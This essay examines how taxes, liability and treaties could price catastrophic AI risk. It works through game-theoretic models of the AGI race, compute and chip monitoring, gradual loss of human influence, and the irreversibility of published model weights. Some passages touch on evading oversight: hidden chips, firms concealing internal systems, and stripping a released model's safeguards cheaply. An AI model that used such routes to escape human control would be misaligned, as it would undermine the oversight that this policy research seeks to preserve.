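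If Nordhaus is right, a government can calculate an expected-harm tax as long as it takes care over rare events. Weitzman's argument implies that much of the tax rate may come from a limit that somebody has chosen, although the correct tax is not infinite. Nordhaus's criticisms of the infinity are convincing, but they do not remove this practical problem, which appears in the last line of the table even though nothing there is infinite.

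Even the probability of a catastrophe may be in dispute. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction run from 0% to almost 100%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). An official could justify almost any tax by choosing which of these estimates to multiply by the loss. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk and would often prefer not to build AI systems that carry it, but the second result can reverse if the benefits of extreme wealth have no upper limit.

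### Several catastrophes at once

Even when the harm from a catastrophe can be measured well, its correct price may depend on the other catastrophes society faces. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that society cannot decide which major threats to avert by weighing the costs and benefits of averting each one separately.

In a simple case of the model, two identical threats could each make everyone much poorer. Averting either one is worth giving up half of all future consumption and costs 37.5% of it, so each looks worthwhile on its own. But once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only a third of the remaining consumption and still costs 37.5% of it, so society should avert only one.

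The first measure is worth more because each threat might strike people whom the other has already impoverished, which makes each worse while the other exists. An analyst who ignored the second threat would value averting the first at only a third of consumption and would reject it. If she did this for both, society would avert neither. The same difficulty affects taxes large enough to reshape the economy, because the right charge for one danger depends on what people are doing about the others. The difficulty hardly matters for small risks like the factory's smoke.

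### Charging for near misses

Courts cannot award damages after an extinction, but they can after a smaller accident that might have become one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts in such cases add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the actual victims, to charge the developer for the larger risk it took. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the threat of these damages deters firms with few assets.

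In the example of the trillion-dollar harm, suppose that near misses are a thousand times as common as the catastrophe, however much the firm spends on precautions. A penalty of $1 billion for each near miss, which the firm's assets would just cover, would make the expected penalty equal to the expected harm at every level of care. The firm would then spend the right amount on precautions, $99 million a year.

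If near misses were only a hundred times as common as catastrophes, the penalty for each one would have to be 10 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. Near misses must outnumber catastrophes by at least the ratio of the harm to what the firm can pay. Insurance cover of 100 billion would reduce the necessary ratio from a thousand to ten.

The court must also know the ratio, and estimating it from near misses alone takes a long time. After 50 near misses without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one becomes a catastrophe could still be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 near misses without a catastrophe. A hundred firms with one near miss each per decade would need 300 years to produce that many. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, any record that people can read will contain no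 catastrophes, however likely they were.

Engineers can learn faster by studying the steps that lead to an accident. If an accident happens only when three safeguards fail, and each fails independently one time in ten, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. A few dozen observations of each safeguard are enough for a rough estimate. But if a single fault can disable all three, the chance could be as high as one in ten, which would make the correct penalty a hundred times as large.

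Making firms pay for near misses can also encourage the wrong precautions. One precaution might halve only the number of small accidents, while another might halve only the chance of the catastrophe. A firm that pays only for near misses will take the first and ignore the second. It may also conceal near misses. Weil's proposal is therefore most useful where small and large accidents have the same causes and outsiders can see the small ones, and it cannot help with a catastrophe that gives no warning.

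A risk fee works without an accident having to happen first. The government would charge the firm its expected harm every year, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's tax on new technologies, and lower the fee when the firm took more care. In the example, a firm with the right precautions would pay 100 million a year, which a firm worth 1 billion might be able to afford. If the government estimated the harm at a tenth of its true size, the fee would still remove about 95% of the loss from inadequate precautions. The same error would matter more for the decision whether to operate at all, because the firm would then pay only about 32 million, and many firms that a correct fee would close would stay open.

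### The case for liability

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict this. In his model, businesses choose between two new technologies, either of which may prove harmful, and people can discover the harm only by using them. He finds that liability does at least as well as a tax on harm, which does at least as well as a ban on adoption, and that a ban on research does worst.

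The comparison with taxes depends on when the government can act. As Guerreiro and colleagues noted, an ex ante tax can achieve the best outcome in Gans's model. Liability does better only under Gans's assumption that the government can tax a technology after someone has shown it to be harmful, but not before. An untested technology is then not taxed, while a business that faces liability already allows for the damages it might owe. Gans considers it politically difficult to tax a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. This is a reasonable objection to risk fees, but it concerns what governments will do and does not show that charging after the harm is better in principle.

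Bans do badly because the possible harm in the model is moderate, larger than the benefit of an early version of the technology but smaller than the benefit of an improved one. Further research can therefore make even a harmful technology worth using, and a ban removes that possibility. Gans notes that if the harm exceeds the benefit of the improved version, no one should adopt a technology known to be harmful, which strengthens the case for a ban.

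A loss too large to pay also undermines liability. If the improved technology brings a benefit of 2 and a 20% chance of a harm of 1.5, a liable business expects to pay 0.3 and gain 1.7, which is also society's expected gain. If the harm is instead 1,000, society's expected loss is 198. But Gans caps the penalty at the benefit from using the technology, so the business expects to pay only 0.4 and still gain 1.6. A penalty with this cap can never make adoption unprofitable, however great the harm. A tax equal to the expected harm would be 200, which would stop adoption.

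In the model, people can learn that a technology is harmful by using it in the first period, and choose differently in the second. If the harm can happen only once and ends the activity or the society, they discover it too late to choose differently. Gans also considers laboratory research that reveals harm before adoption, and finds that this can be a reason to research first and adopt later. His ranking is therefore persuasive for harms that a business can pay for and people can recover from, such as most product defects, but it does not apply to a loss that no one could pay for.

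## Whether a tax could slow a race to build advanced AI

Some harm from AI may be gradual enough for an ordinary corrective tax to address. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies one possible case, in which firms replace too many workers with AI because each firm keeps all the wages it saves, while the dismissed workers' lost spending reduces every firm's sales.

### A tax on automation

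In the paper's illustrative example, with figures scaled to a wage of 100, seven identical firms sell to the same customers. A task costs 100 if a worker does it and 30 if AI does. A dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each automated task therefore lowers the firms' combined sales by 35, but the automating firm loses only 5 of that. Adapting AI to the work costs almost nothing for the easiest task and 100 for the hardest.

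Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, the point at which adapting the next one would cost 65, or the 70 it saves minus the 5 it loses in sales. If all seven firms stopped at 35%, each would gain about 6% of its original wage bill from automation instead of less than 2%, and workers would lose 25% of their income instead of 46%. A tax of 30 per automated task, equal to the sales that the other six firms lose, would make them stop there. The 30 leaves out the workers' own losses, so a government that cared about them would set a higher tax.

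This case meets the assumptions behind Pigou's remedy. The firms' joint profit has a single peak, the lost sales appear soon after the layoffs, and the government can correct the tax rate if it is wrong. Each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what it expects the others to do, so there is no worse equilibrium that could persist under the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on all profits would not help, because a firm that keeps a fixed share of its profit still automates up to the same point. A voluntary agreement would not hold either, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

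The rate is harder to set if AI also produces more per task than a worker does. Firms then automate partly to take customers from one another, and a tax of 30 is too low. If dismissed workers found better-paid jobs, automation would raise sales and the same rule would give a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers are unlikely to find such jobs for now, because those dismissed in past waves of layoffs had large, lasting income losses.

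### What a tax on AI development could charge for

American lawmakers have begun to propose taxes on AI, though mostly for purposes other than slowing a race. Among the proposals that Faivre and Cen list, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would have technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity. These measures could raise money and compensate people, but none charges a laboratory for speeding up the development of a dangerous system.

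To slow a race to build advanced AI, a tax would have to reach the training of new models. A charge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, would fall mainly on people who use finished models. A tax on purchases of computing power would cover training, but a company could escape it by building its own data centres unless the tax also applied to internal use. Faivre and Cen favour charging early in the supply chain when a harm is hard to reverse. However, they regard both the probability and the size of a catastrophic harm as inherently speculative, so there is no obvious rate at which to set the tax.

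Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at a wide range of intellectual work. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. If there are few, more resources may make the outcome safer because firms have enough to spend on both speed and safety, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. With few firms, a tax on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

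The effect reverses above a critical number of firms. Firms then race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Several sets of incentives can produce this seemingly irrational behavior, and a tax works better against some than others.

### Three forms of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. In a coordination game, each laboratory does better by making the same choice as its rival. The table gives one laboratory's payoffs in an example of each game. The two examples differ only in the payoff a laboratory gets from racing while its rival pauses.

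| The laboratory | Its rival | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Pauses | 5 | 3 |
| Pauses | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

Suppose both laboratories are racing and a regulator taxes each for the harm it currently does to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory that raced alone would get 5, and its rival's racing reduces this to 2, so the tax is 3. A laboratory that races now gets 2 − 3 = −1, so it pauses. The tax has to stay in place because, without it, a laboratory whose rival has paused would still gain 1 by racing.

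In the coordination game, the rival's racing reduces the laboratory's payoff only from 3 to 2, so Pigou's rule sets the tax at 1. A laboratory still gets 1 after tax if both race and would get nothing if it paused alone, so both continue to race. The tax leaves the worse equilibrium in place, as it did in Sturm's traditional economy. A tax above 2 would make both laboratories pause, and the government could then remove it, since neither would gain by racing alone. They could also agree to pause without a tax, if each trusted the other to do it.

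The third form is a contest to move first, in which each developer chooses when to deploy a system. Each would like to wait until the system is more valuable or safer, but a developer who waits may lose the prize. Each therefore deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. A tax on deployment makes leading less attractive, so developers deploy later.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, although a LessWrong essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, disputes this. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers fit a coordination game, but they are weak evidence of one, because a laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma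 would also have reason to answer this way to persuade its rivals to pause.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the contest to move first. Two players compete for a prize worth *V*. Whoever deploys first pays a cost of *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the follower receives a share *S* of the prize while the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. Their expected payoffs are

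Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels when a player compares them, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* exceeds *I*.

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 8, and the winner takes everything, so *S* is zero. The table shows how valuable the prize must be for deployment to make sense by three standards.

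| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Leading beats following if the prize exceeds | The leader expects a gain if the prize exceeds | The two players together expect a gain if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 200 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 510 |

If the prize is 20 and the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20. Both would lose nothing if neither deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens, here 10 to 35, the "suicide region". A larger loss widens the region because it makes more deployments harmful without preventing any.

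A charge that only the deployer pays does not cancel out. Suppose the deployer must pay 200 if the system proves unsafe, and the chance of this is 20%. The penalty then adds 40 to the expected cost of leading and nothing to the cost of following. The prize must now exceed 60 before anyone deploys, which is the right threshold for the two players together when each would lose 100. In general, Tan finds that the penalty must be 2*D*, twice the loss to each player.

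The penalty must cover both players' losses, although Pigou's rule would seem to call for only 100, the harm to the other player. The deployer's own loss does not deter it, because it would suffer the same loss if it were the follower. Tan counts only the two competitors' losses, and adding everyone else's would make the penalty far larger.

A tax of 40, due at deployment whether or not the system proves safe, would have the same effect as the penalty of 200. It would also be collected before any catastrophe, which might leave nobody to collect a penalty. Tan similarly proposes that developers deposit money in advance with an independent custodian and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In his equation, however, they lose the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. If they lost it for every uncertified deployment, a deposit of 40 would be enough. Tan accepts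 that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but in this example even a penalty of 50 would raise the threshold from 10 to 22.5.

Sharing the prize also delays deployment, because developers lose less by following. In the example with a loss of 100, guaranteeing the follower about 42% of the prize would raise the threshold to 60. A "windfall clause", in which developers promise in advance to share exceptional profits, could provide this guarantee. If the loss were ten times as large, the right share would rise only to 49%, whereas the right penalty would rise tenfold. At 50%, nobody would gain by going first. But close to 50%, small errors in the share change the threshold a lot. At a loss of 1,000, setting the share at 48% instead of 49% would roughly halve it.

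### If waiting makes the system safer

The entire loss from a catastrophe cancels out of a player's decision only if holding back does nothing to reduce the risk. Tan says that waiting does nothing to reduce it, but his model also assumes that a system becomes safer the longer researchers work on it. These two claims are consistent only if the rival deploys at once whenever a player holds back.

Suppose the rival would instead deploy a year later, when the chance of a catastrophe had fallen from 20% to 16%. With a prize of 20, a player who leads now expects 8 − 0.2*D*, and one who follows a year later expects −0.16*D*. The 16% risk is present either way and cancels out of the comparison, so leading now is better only if the extra 4 percentage points of risk outweigh less than 8, which means *D* must be below 200. If the loss were 1,000, the player would wait. A large enough catastrophe therefore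 deters a player from leading now, as long as waiting lowers its probability by even a few percentage points.

Beliefs about the rival can also have the opposite effect. If a laboratory thinks its own system has a 20% chance of failing and its rival's has 24%, it regards following as more dangerous than leading. With a loss of 100, the prize threshold at which it deploys falls from 10 to 5, and with a loss of 200 it would deploy however small the prize. If two laboratories each believe this of the other, fear of a catastrophe speeds both up. This belief is dangerous without a tax, but it changes the correct tax only slightly, from 40 to 44 at a loss of 100.

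In other models, the prospect of a larger catastrophe can stop a race. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable. Its players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players assume that their rival is already racing.

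*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, pausing is completely safe and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

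A simplified version of their game shows how both results can be right. Let the prize be 1 and each state's loss from a catastrophe be *C*. The states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that pauses alone always loses. If the rival pauses, a state expects 0.5 from pausing and 0.85 − 0.15*C* from racing, so it prefers to pause once *C* exceeds about 2.3. If the rival races, it expects −0.15*C* from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* from racing. The expected loss from catastrophe is then the same either way, so racing is better at any value of *C*. Tan's result applies when the rival will race regardless, and the more hopeful result applies when the rival is prepared to pause.

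If *C* is above 2.3, a tax on racing slightly larger than 0.425 would make both states pause, and the pause would last even after the tax was removed. A smaller tax would be enough if winning mattered less. For example, if the loser still received 30% of the prize's value, a tax of 0.30 would be enough, and a mutual pause would be stable once *C* exceeded 1.3. The draft paper *Against racing to AGI* argues that advocates of racing overestimate its private benefits. If so, such a pause would be easier to achieve.

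The full model also allows one state to be ahead. The leader may then prefer to pause, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. To slow the race, a tax would have to apply to the state behind. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, since neither state can be sure that sprinting would win the race.

### When rivals can see one another

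The players in these games cannot respond to each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms improves its system at the same fixed speed until it decides to stop for good. Only advancing the leading system creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. A lead raises a firm's profits but does not win it the whole prize, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

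Suppose each further year of progress raises a firm's profit by 8%, and the yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. For the first eight years, progress is worth the risk to a firm even if its rival has stopped. After that, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both therefore stop after eight years, because each knows the other will follow. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with immediate observation no equilibrium continues past the point at which a firm would stop once its rival had stopped.

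This is much better than racing forever, but the firms stop only when the risk becomes too high for their own profits. In the example, there is a 27% chance of disaster before they stop.

Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule implies how a tax would affect the race, though they do not analyse one. A flat tax on profits would not change when firms stop, because it would reduce a firm's potential gain from progress and its potential loss in a disaster by the same proportion. A tax rate that rose with the power of the firm's system would work better. If it cut the yearly growth in profit from 8% to 5%, both firms would stop after five years, when the tax would be only about 14% of profits, and the chance of a disaster would fall from 27% to 12%.

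Slow or unreliable news makes stopping harder, because a firm that stops falls behind until its rival finds out. Let λ be a constant yearly risk of disaster, α the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β the loss from its rival's, and *r* the rate at which firms discount the future. In a version of the model where these never change, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped is longer than

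(λ − α + β)/(*r*α)

If λ is 10%, α is 8%, β is 4% and *r* is 5%, this is 15 years. With these figures, a few months of secrecy would not keep a race going.

Distrust is a greater obstacle. Some rivals may never stop, even after learning that the other firm has. In this example, if that news takes a year on average to arrive, a firm prefers stopping first to racing forever only if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will stop in response. Faster news usually helps, but it can also undermine a plan for both firms to stop on an agreed date, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. A tax does not depend on such trust if the firms know that a government will collect it from both.

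In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms can go. There is no danger as long as the leading system does not get ahead of this research. Firms can either race or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research allows.

Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the yearly risk is constant whenever firms are ahead of that research. With α at 8% and β at 4%, firms that start level can keep pacing only if the risk is at least 2%, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium once the risk exceeds 4%. A tax that cut α to 5% would lower these thresholds to 0.5% and 2.5%. The table shows which patterns are possible at different levels of risk.

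| Yearly risk when firms are ahead of safety research | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Racing | Racing |
| 1% | Racing | Racing or pacing |
| 3% | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| 5% | Pacing | Pacing |

At a risk of 3%, the tax removes the racing equilibrium. At 1%, it makes pacing possible but doesn't rule out racing, so something else has to move the firms to pacing. A tax too small to rule out racing might therefore have to be combined with a joint announcement or a temporarily higher rate.

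Firms also use systems internally before releasing them. If rivals learn about these systems only after a delay, a firm can build up a lead in secret. Without the tax, and with the same discount rate of 5%, pacing in this example would survive a delay of about 20 years if the risk were 3%, but only about 20 months if it were 2.1%. Hidden progress therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, access to internal work so they can report it early.

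No data settle which of these models is closest to the real race. The assumption that a lead brings somewhat higher profits fits today's market, in which several companies sell competing systems. Tan's assumption fits a system that would give its owner lasting control over everyone else, and nobody has built one yet. The case for relying on mutual observation is therefore stronger at the current stage of the race than at the final one.

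### A tax that reaches only one side

A national tax does not apply to a foreign rival, but it may still change what the rival does. Suppose one laboratory in the payoff table must pay a tax of 3 for racing and its foreign rival is untaxed. The taxed laboratory pauses in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival then earns 5 by racing and 4 by pausing, so it races on alone and the country with the tax loses the race. In the coordination game, the rival earns 3 by racing and 4 by pausing, so it pauses as well and the race ends.

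A one-sided tax also has some effect in Tan's contest. With a loss of 100, a tax of 40 on the home developer raises its threshold from 10 to 60. The home developer will then not deploy while the prize is worth less than 60, so the foreign developer can wait until it expects to gain from deploying, which happens when the prize is worth 35. That is later than 10, but still too early for the two developers together. The effect disappears if there are two untaxed developers abroad, because they will race each other. It also depends on the foreign developer believing that the tax will last.

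The taxed laboratory may also move its computing abroad. A tax on the use of AI is harder to escape, and Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already collect taxes on digital services through the seller. Such a tax would make the taxing country's market less profitable for every developer, wherever it trains its models, but it would not reduce any military advantage from AI. If the competitors are governments, as in Tan's model, no higher authority can tax them, so a treaty would have to replace the tax.

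A laboratory could also slow down on its own, but models differ on whether its rivals would follow. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that, in the race Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, a firm that convincingly commits to more caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives a numerical example in which a firm that is slightly ahead slows to the pace of safety research while its rival keeps racing. If the rival slows to the same pace after catching up, both remain safe for good. If the rival races on and the leader has to start racing again, the leader's expected profits are about 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout.

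The heads of several AI laboratories say they would like to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon said they supported this. But in the January exchange quoted in *Racing to Ruin*, Amodei had also said that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to achieve.

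A tax needs no agreement between competitors, which matters most if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each laboratory would gain by breaking an agreement. In a coordination game, an agreement that the laboratories trusted would be the easier remedy. Another advantage of a tax is that Congress can pass it with a simple majority, while most other regulation may need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

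## Which changes brought by AI could not be undone

If a tax comes too late to slow the race to build advanced AI, the damage depends on what governments can still reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman's model represents this with one number, the chance that a sector cannot go back to its old technology. In practice, some changes are harder to reverse than others. A company can replace an AI model if it pays for the work, but governments could regain control of scattered computer chips only by acting together. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A tax might slow some of these changes if it came early, or reverse a few if it came later.

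### Dependence in firms and services

Many American companies build services on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned against relying on these models in a report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their main precedent was telecoms equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen warn that removing Chinese models once they are widely used would also take several years and cost billions.

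The companies' own experience so far suggests that switching models is easier than that. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for newer versions, so these companies depend less on their suppliers than they would if they rented access.

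A later tax could reverse this kind of dependence, but it would have to be higher than an early one. Suppose a Chinese model saves a company 100,000 a year compared with an American one, and both cost the same to install. A tax on the Chinese model of slightly more than 100,000 a year would make the company choose the American one. Now suppose the company has already installed the Chinese model, would have to spend 300,000 to switch, and expects to need a model for three more years. Switching would add 100,000 a year to its costs, so the tax would have to exceed 200,000 a year.

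Finding out whom to tax is harder. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so there was no sale to tax. Companies can also adapt a model and sell it under another name. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" to help buyers see which models a product contains, and a tax on Chinese models would need something similar.

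Switching away from an AI model may become harder as its users come to rely on one another's work. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to new versions, which attract more users. If this loop works as it does in Arthur's market, the subsidy needed to attract users to a rival grows with Qwen's lead. The chairmen want to support American open-weight models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. One advantage of a ban over a small tax is that it moves many users at once, so none of them has to leave first.

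### Chips that governments cannot find

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He considers a plan to ban training runs above a certain amount of computation. To enforce the ban, governments would gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the ban. Each country would also need a way to check that the others were complying.

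Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a plan harder or impossible. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. He puts the spread of chips in the middle group, but writes that it "might be effectively irreversible" if it went far enough. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But smugglers leave no sales records, and states that expect a ban may stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military sites.

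The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world has a million AI chips and governments lose track of 1%, 10,000 are missing, which is at the low end of what Barnett thinks a frontier training run may need. If the world has 20 million, 1% is 200,000, enough for two runs at the high end of his estimate if their owners could link them.

An early tax on chips would reduce sales but would not control where the remaining chips went. A tax only on sales to small buyers would work better, because it would encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. Barnett proposes limiting such sales directly for the same reason. A later tax would do little, since an owner who hides chips from inspectors can also hide them from the tax office. Governments would have to search for hidden chips together, and one uncooperative state with enough chips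 could defeat the effort. The problem would ease somewhat over time, because old chips fail or fall behind new ones, and Barnett thinks new production is much easier to track than chips already sold.

Barnett's other proposals would keep later restraint possible without stopping development now. New chips would carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location and cannot be switched off. Export controls on chip-making equipment would keep production in a few places, and better monitoring would distinguish the training of new models from the use of existing ones. Companies would have to report what their systems can do, any serious incidents and how much hardware they hold. The United States and China could start by exchanging information about major data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals who distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections.

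Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a new system will be able to do before developers train it. A regulator faces the same problem with a lake whose tipping point is unknown. His argument also relies on option value, so its strength depends on what the measures would cost today. Barnett calls that cost relatively small but gives no estimate. His claim would be easier to accept for location devices on new chips than for limits on who may buy them.

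### Gradual loss of human influence

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this need step by step, without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. If a government raises 70% of its revenue from people's work, a general strike can threaten most of its budget. If AI takes over so much work that the share falls to 10%, the same strike can threaten only that 10%, even if the laws on strikes and elections stay the same.

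Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and governments that no longer need taxpayers have less reason to restrain those companies. The researchers conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible because people would no longer have the means to reverse it.

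A tax on automation, like the one that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, could slow the change early on. But a country that imposed the tax alone might lose business to others, so countries would probably have to act together. A later tax would also require voters to still have enough influence to make a government impose it. Paying the revenue to people who have lost their jobs would not restore their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can shift the burden from one part of society to another. People would recover their income, but they would get it from a state that no longer depended on them.

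One objection is that AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt. According to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread like earlier general-purpose technologies, at a pace set by institutions and regulation. *Grounded Scaling* accepts that institutions matter but predicts that AI agents' abilities will improve suddenly once their working environments allow results to be checked reliably. It acknowledges that smooth improvement would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

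The evidence does not settle how fast AI will spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests that barriers to adoption are low. But the overall economic effects had not yet appeared. This could mean that firms are slow to integrate AI, or that productivity will rise only after they reorganise their work. Those who expect rapid adoption add that advanced systems could help solve the problems that slow their own adoption.

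If AI were adopted slowly, governments could observe the early effects and correct their taxes before firms came to depend on it or people lost much of their influence. This would help only if governments used the time, and they might not, because each small step could seem too minor to oppose. Slow adoption is much less reassuring about model weights and research results, because a single developer can make the irreversible choice to publish them.

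Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses of influence reinforce one another but leave out the reactions that would slow them. He asks anyone who predicts a gradual decline to name the social mechanisms involved, meaning the recurrent ways people and institutions respond to technology. Workers may organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they struck over AI in 2023. Countries may also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers could soften the effects of job losses, and that China's government could control deployment more tightly than the American one.

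These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline everywhere at once, but weaker reasons to expect that people would recover their influence. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that the decline could stay gradual for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt might lock a society into its path permanently. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why influence fades, a late revolt would also have less power behind it. Jedlička notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution. His mechanisms would be more useful for prediction if he could say when each one prevails, but he leaves that to later research.

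### Published weights and research results

Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case of strict irreversibility. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. If 10,000 people downloaded a dangerous model and 99.9% of them agreed to delete it, about ten copies would remain, and their owners could make more.

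Even an unpublished model is hard to destroy in a way that others can verify. Training places copies on many chips and saves intermediate versions. A government that deleted every copy could not easily prove this to a rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He therefore thinks it is far easier to prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain it afterwards.

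An AI model cannot be recalled once it is published, but the harm it causes is not always permanent. The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. But banks and software companies can repair the flaws it exploits, so this danger may fade even though the model remains available. Defences against a new biological weapon would probably take much longer to build.

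A charge before publication could work in principle. If publishing a model is worth 50 million to its developer and adds 200 million in expected harm, a fee of 200 million would deter the developer from publishing. But one release may be enough to do most of the harm. Deterring nine of ten developers may therefore only delay the harm until the tenth publishes a similar model, whereas a tax that closes nine of ten equally polluting factories removes nine-tenths of the smoke.

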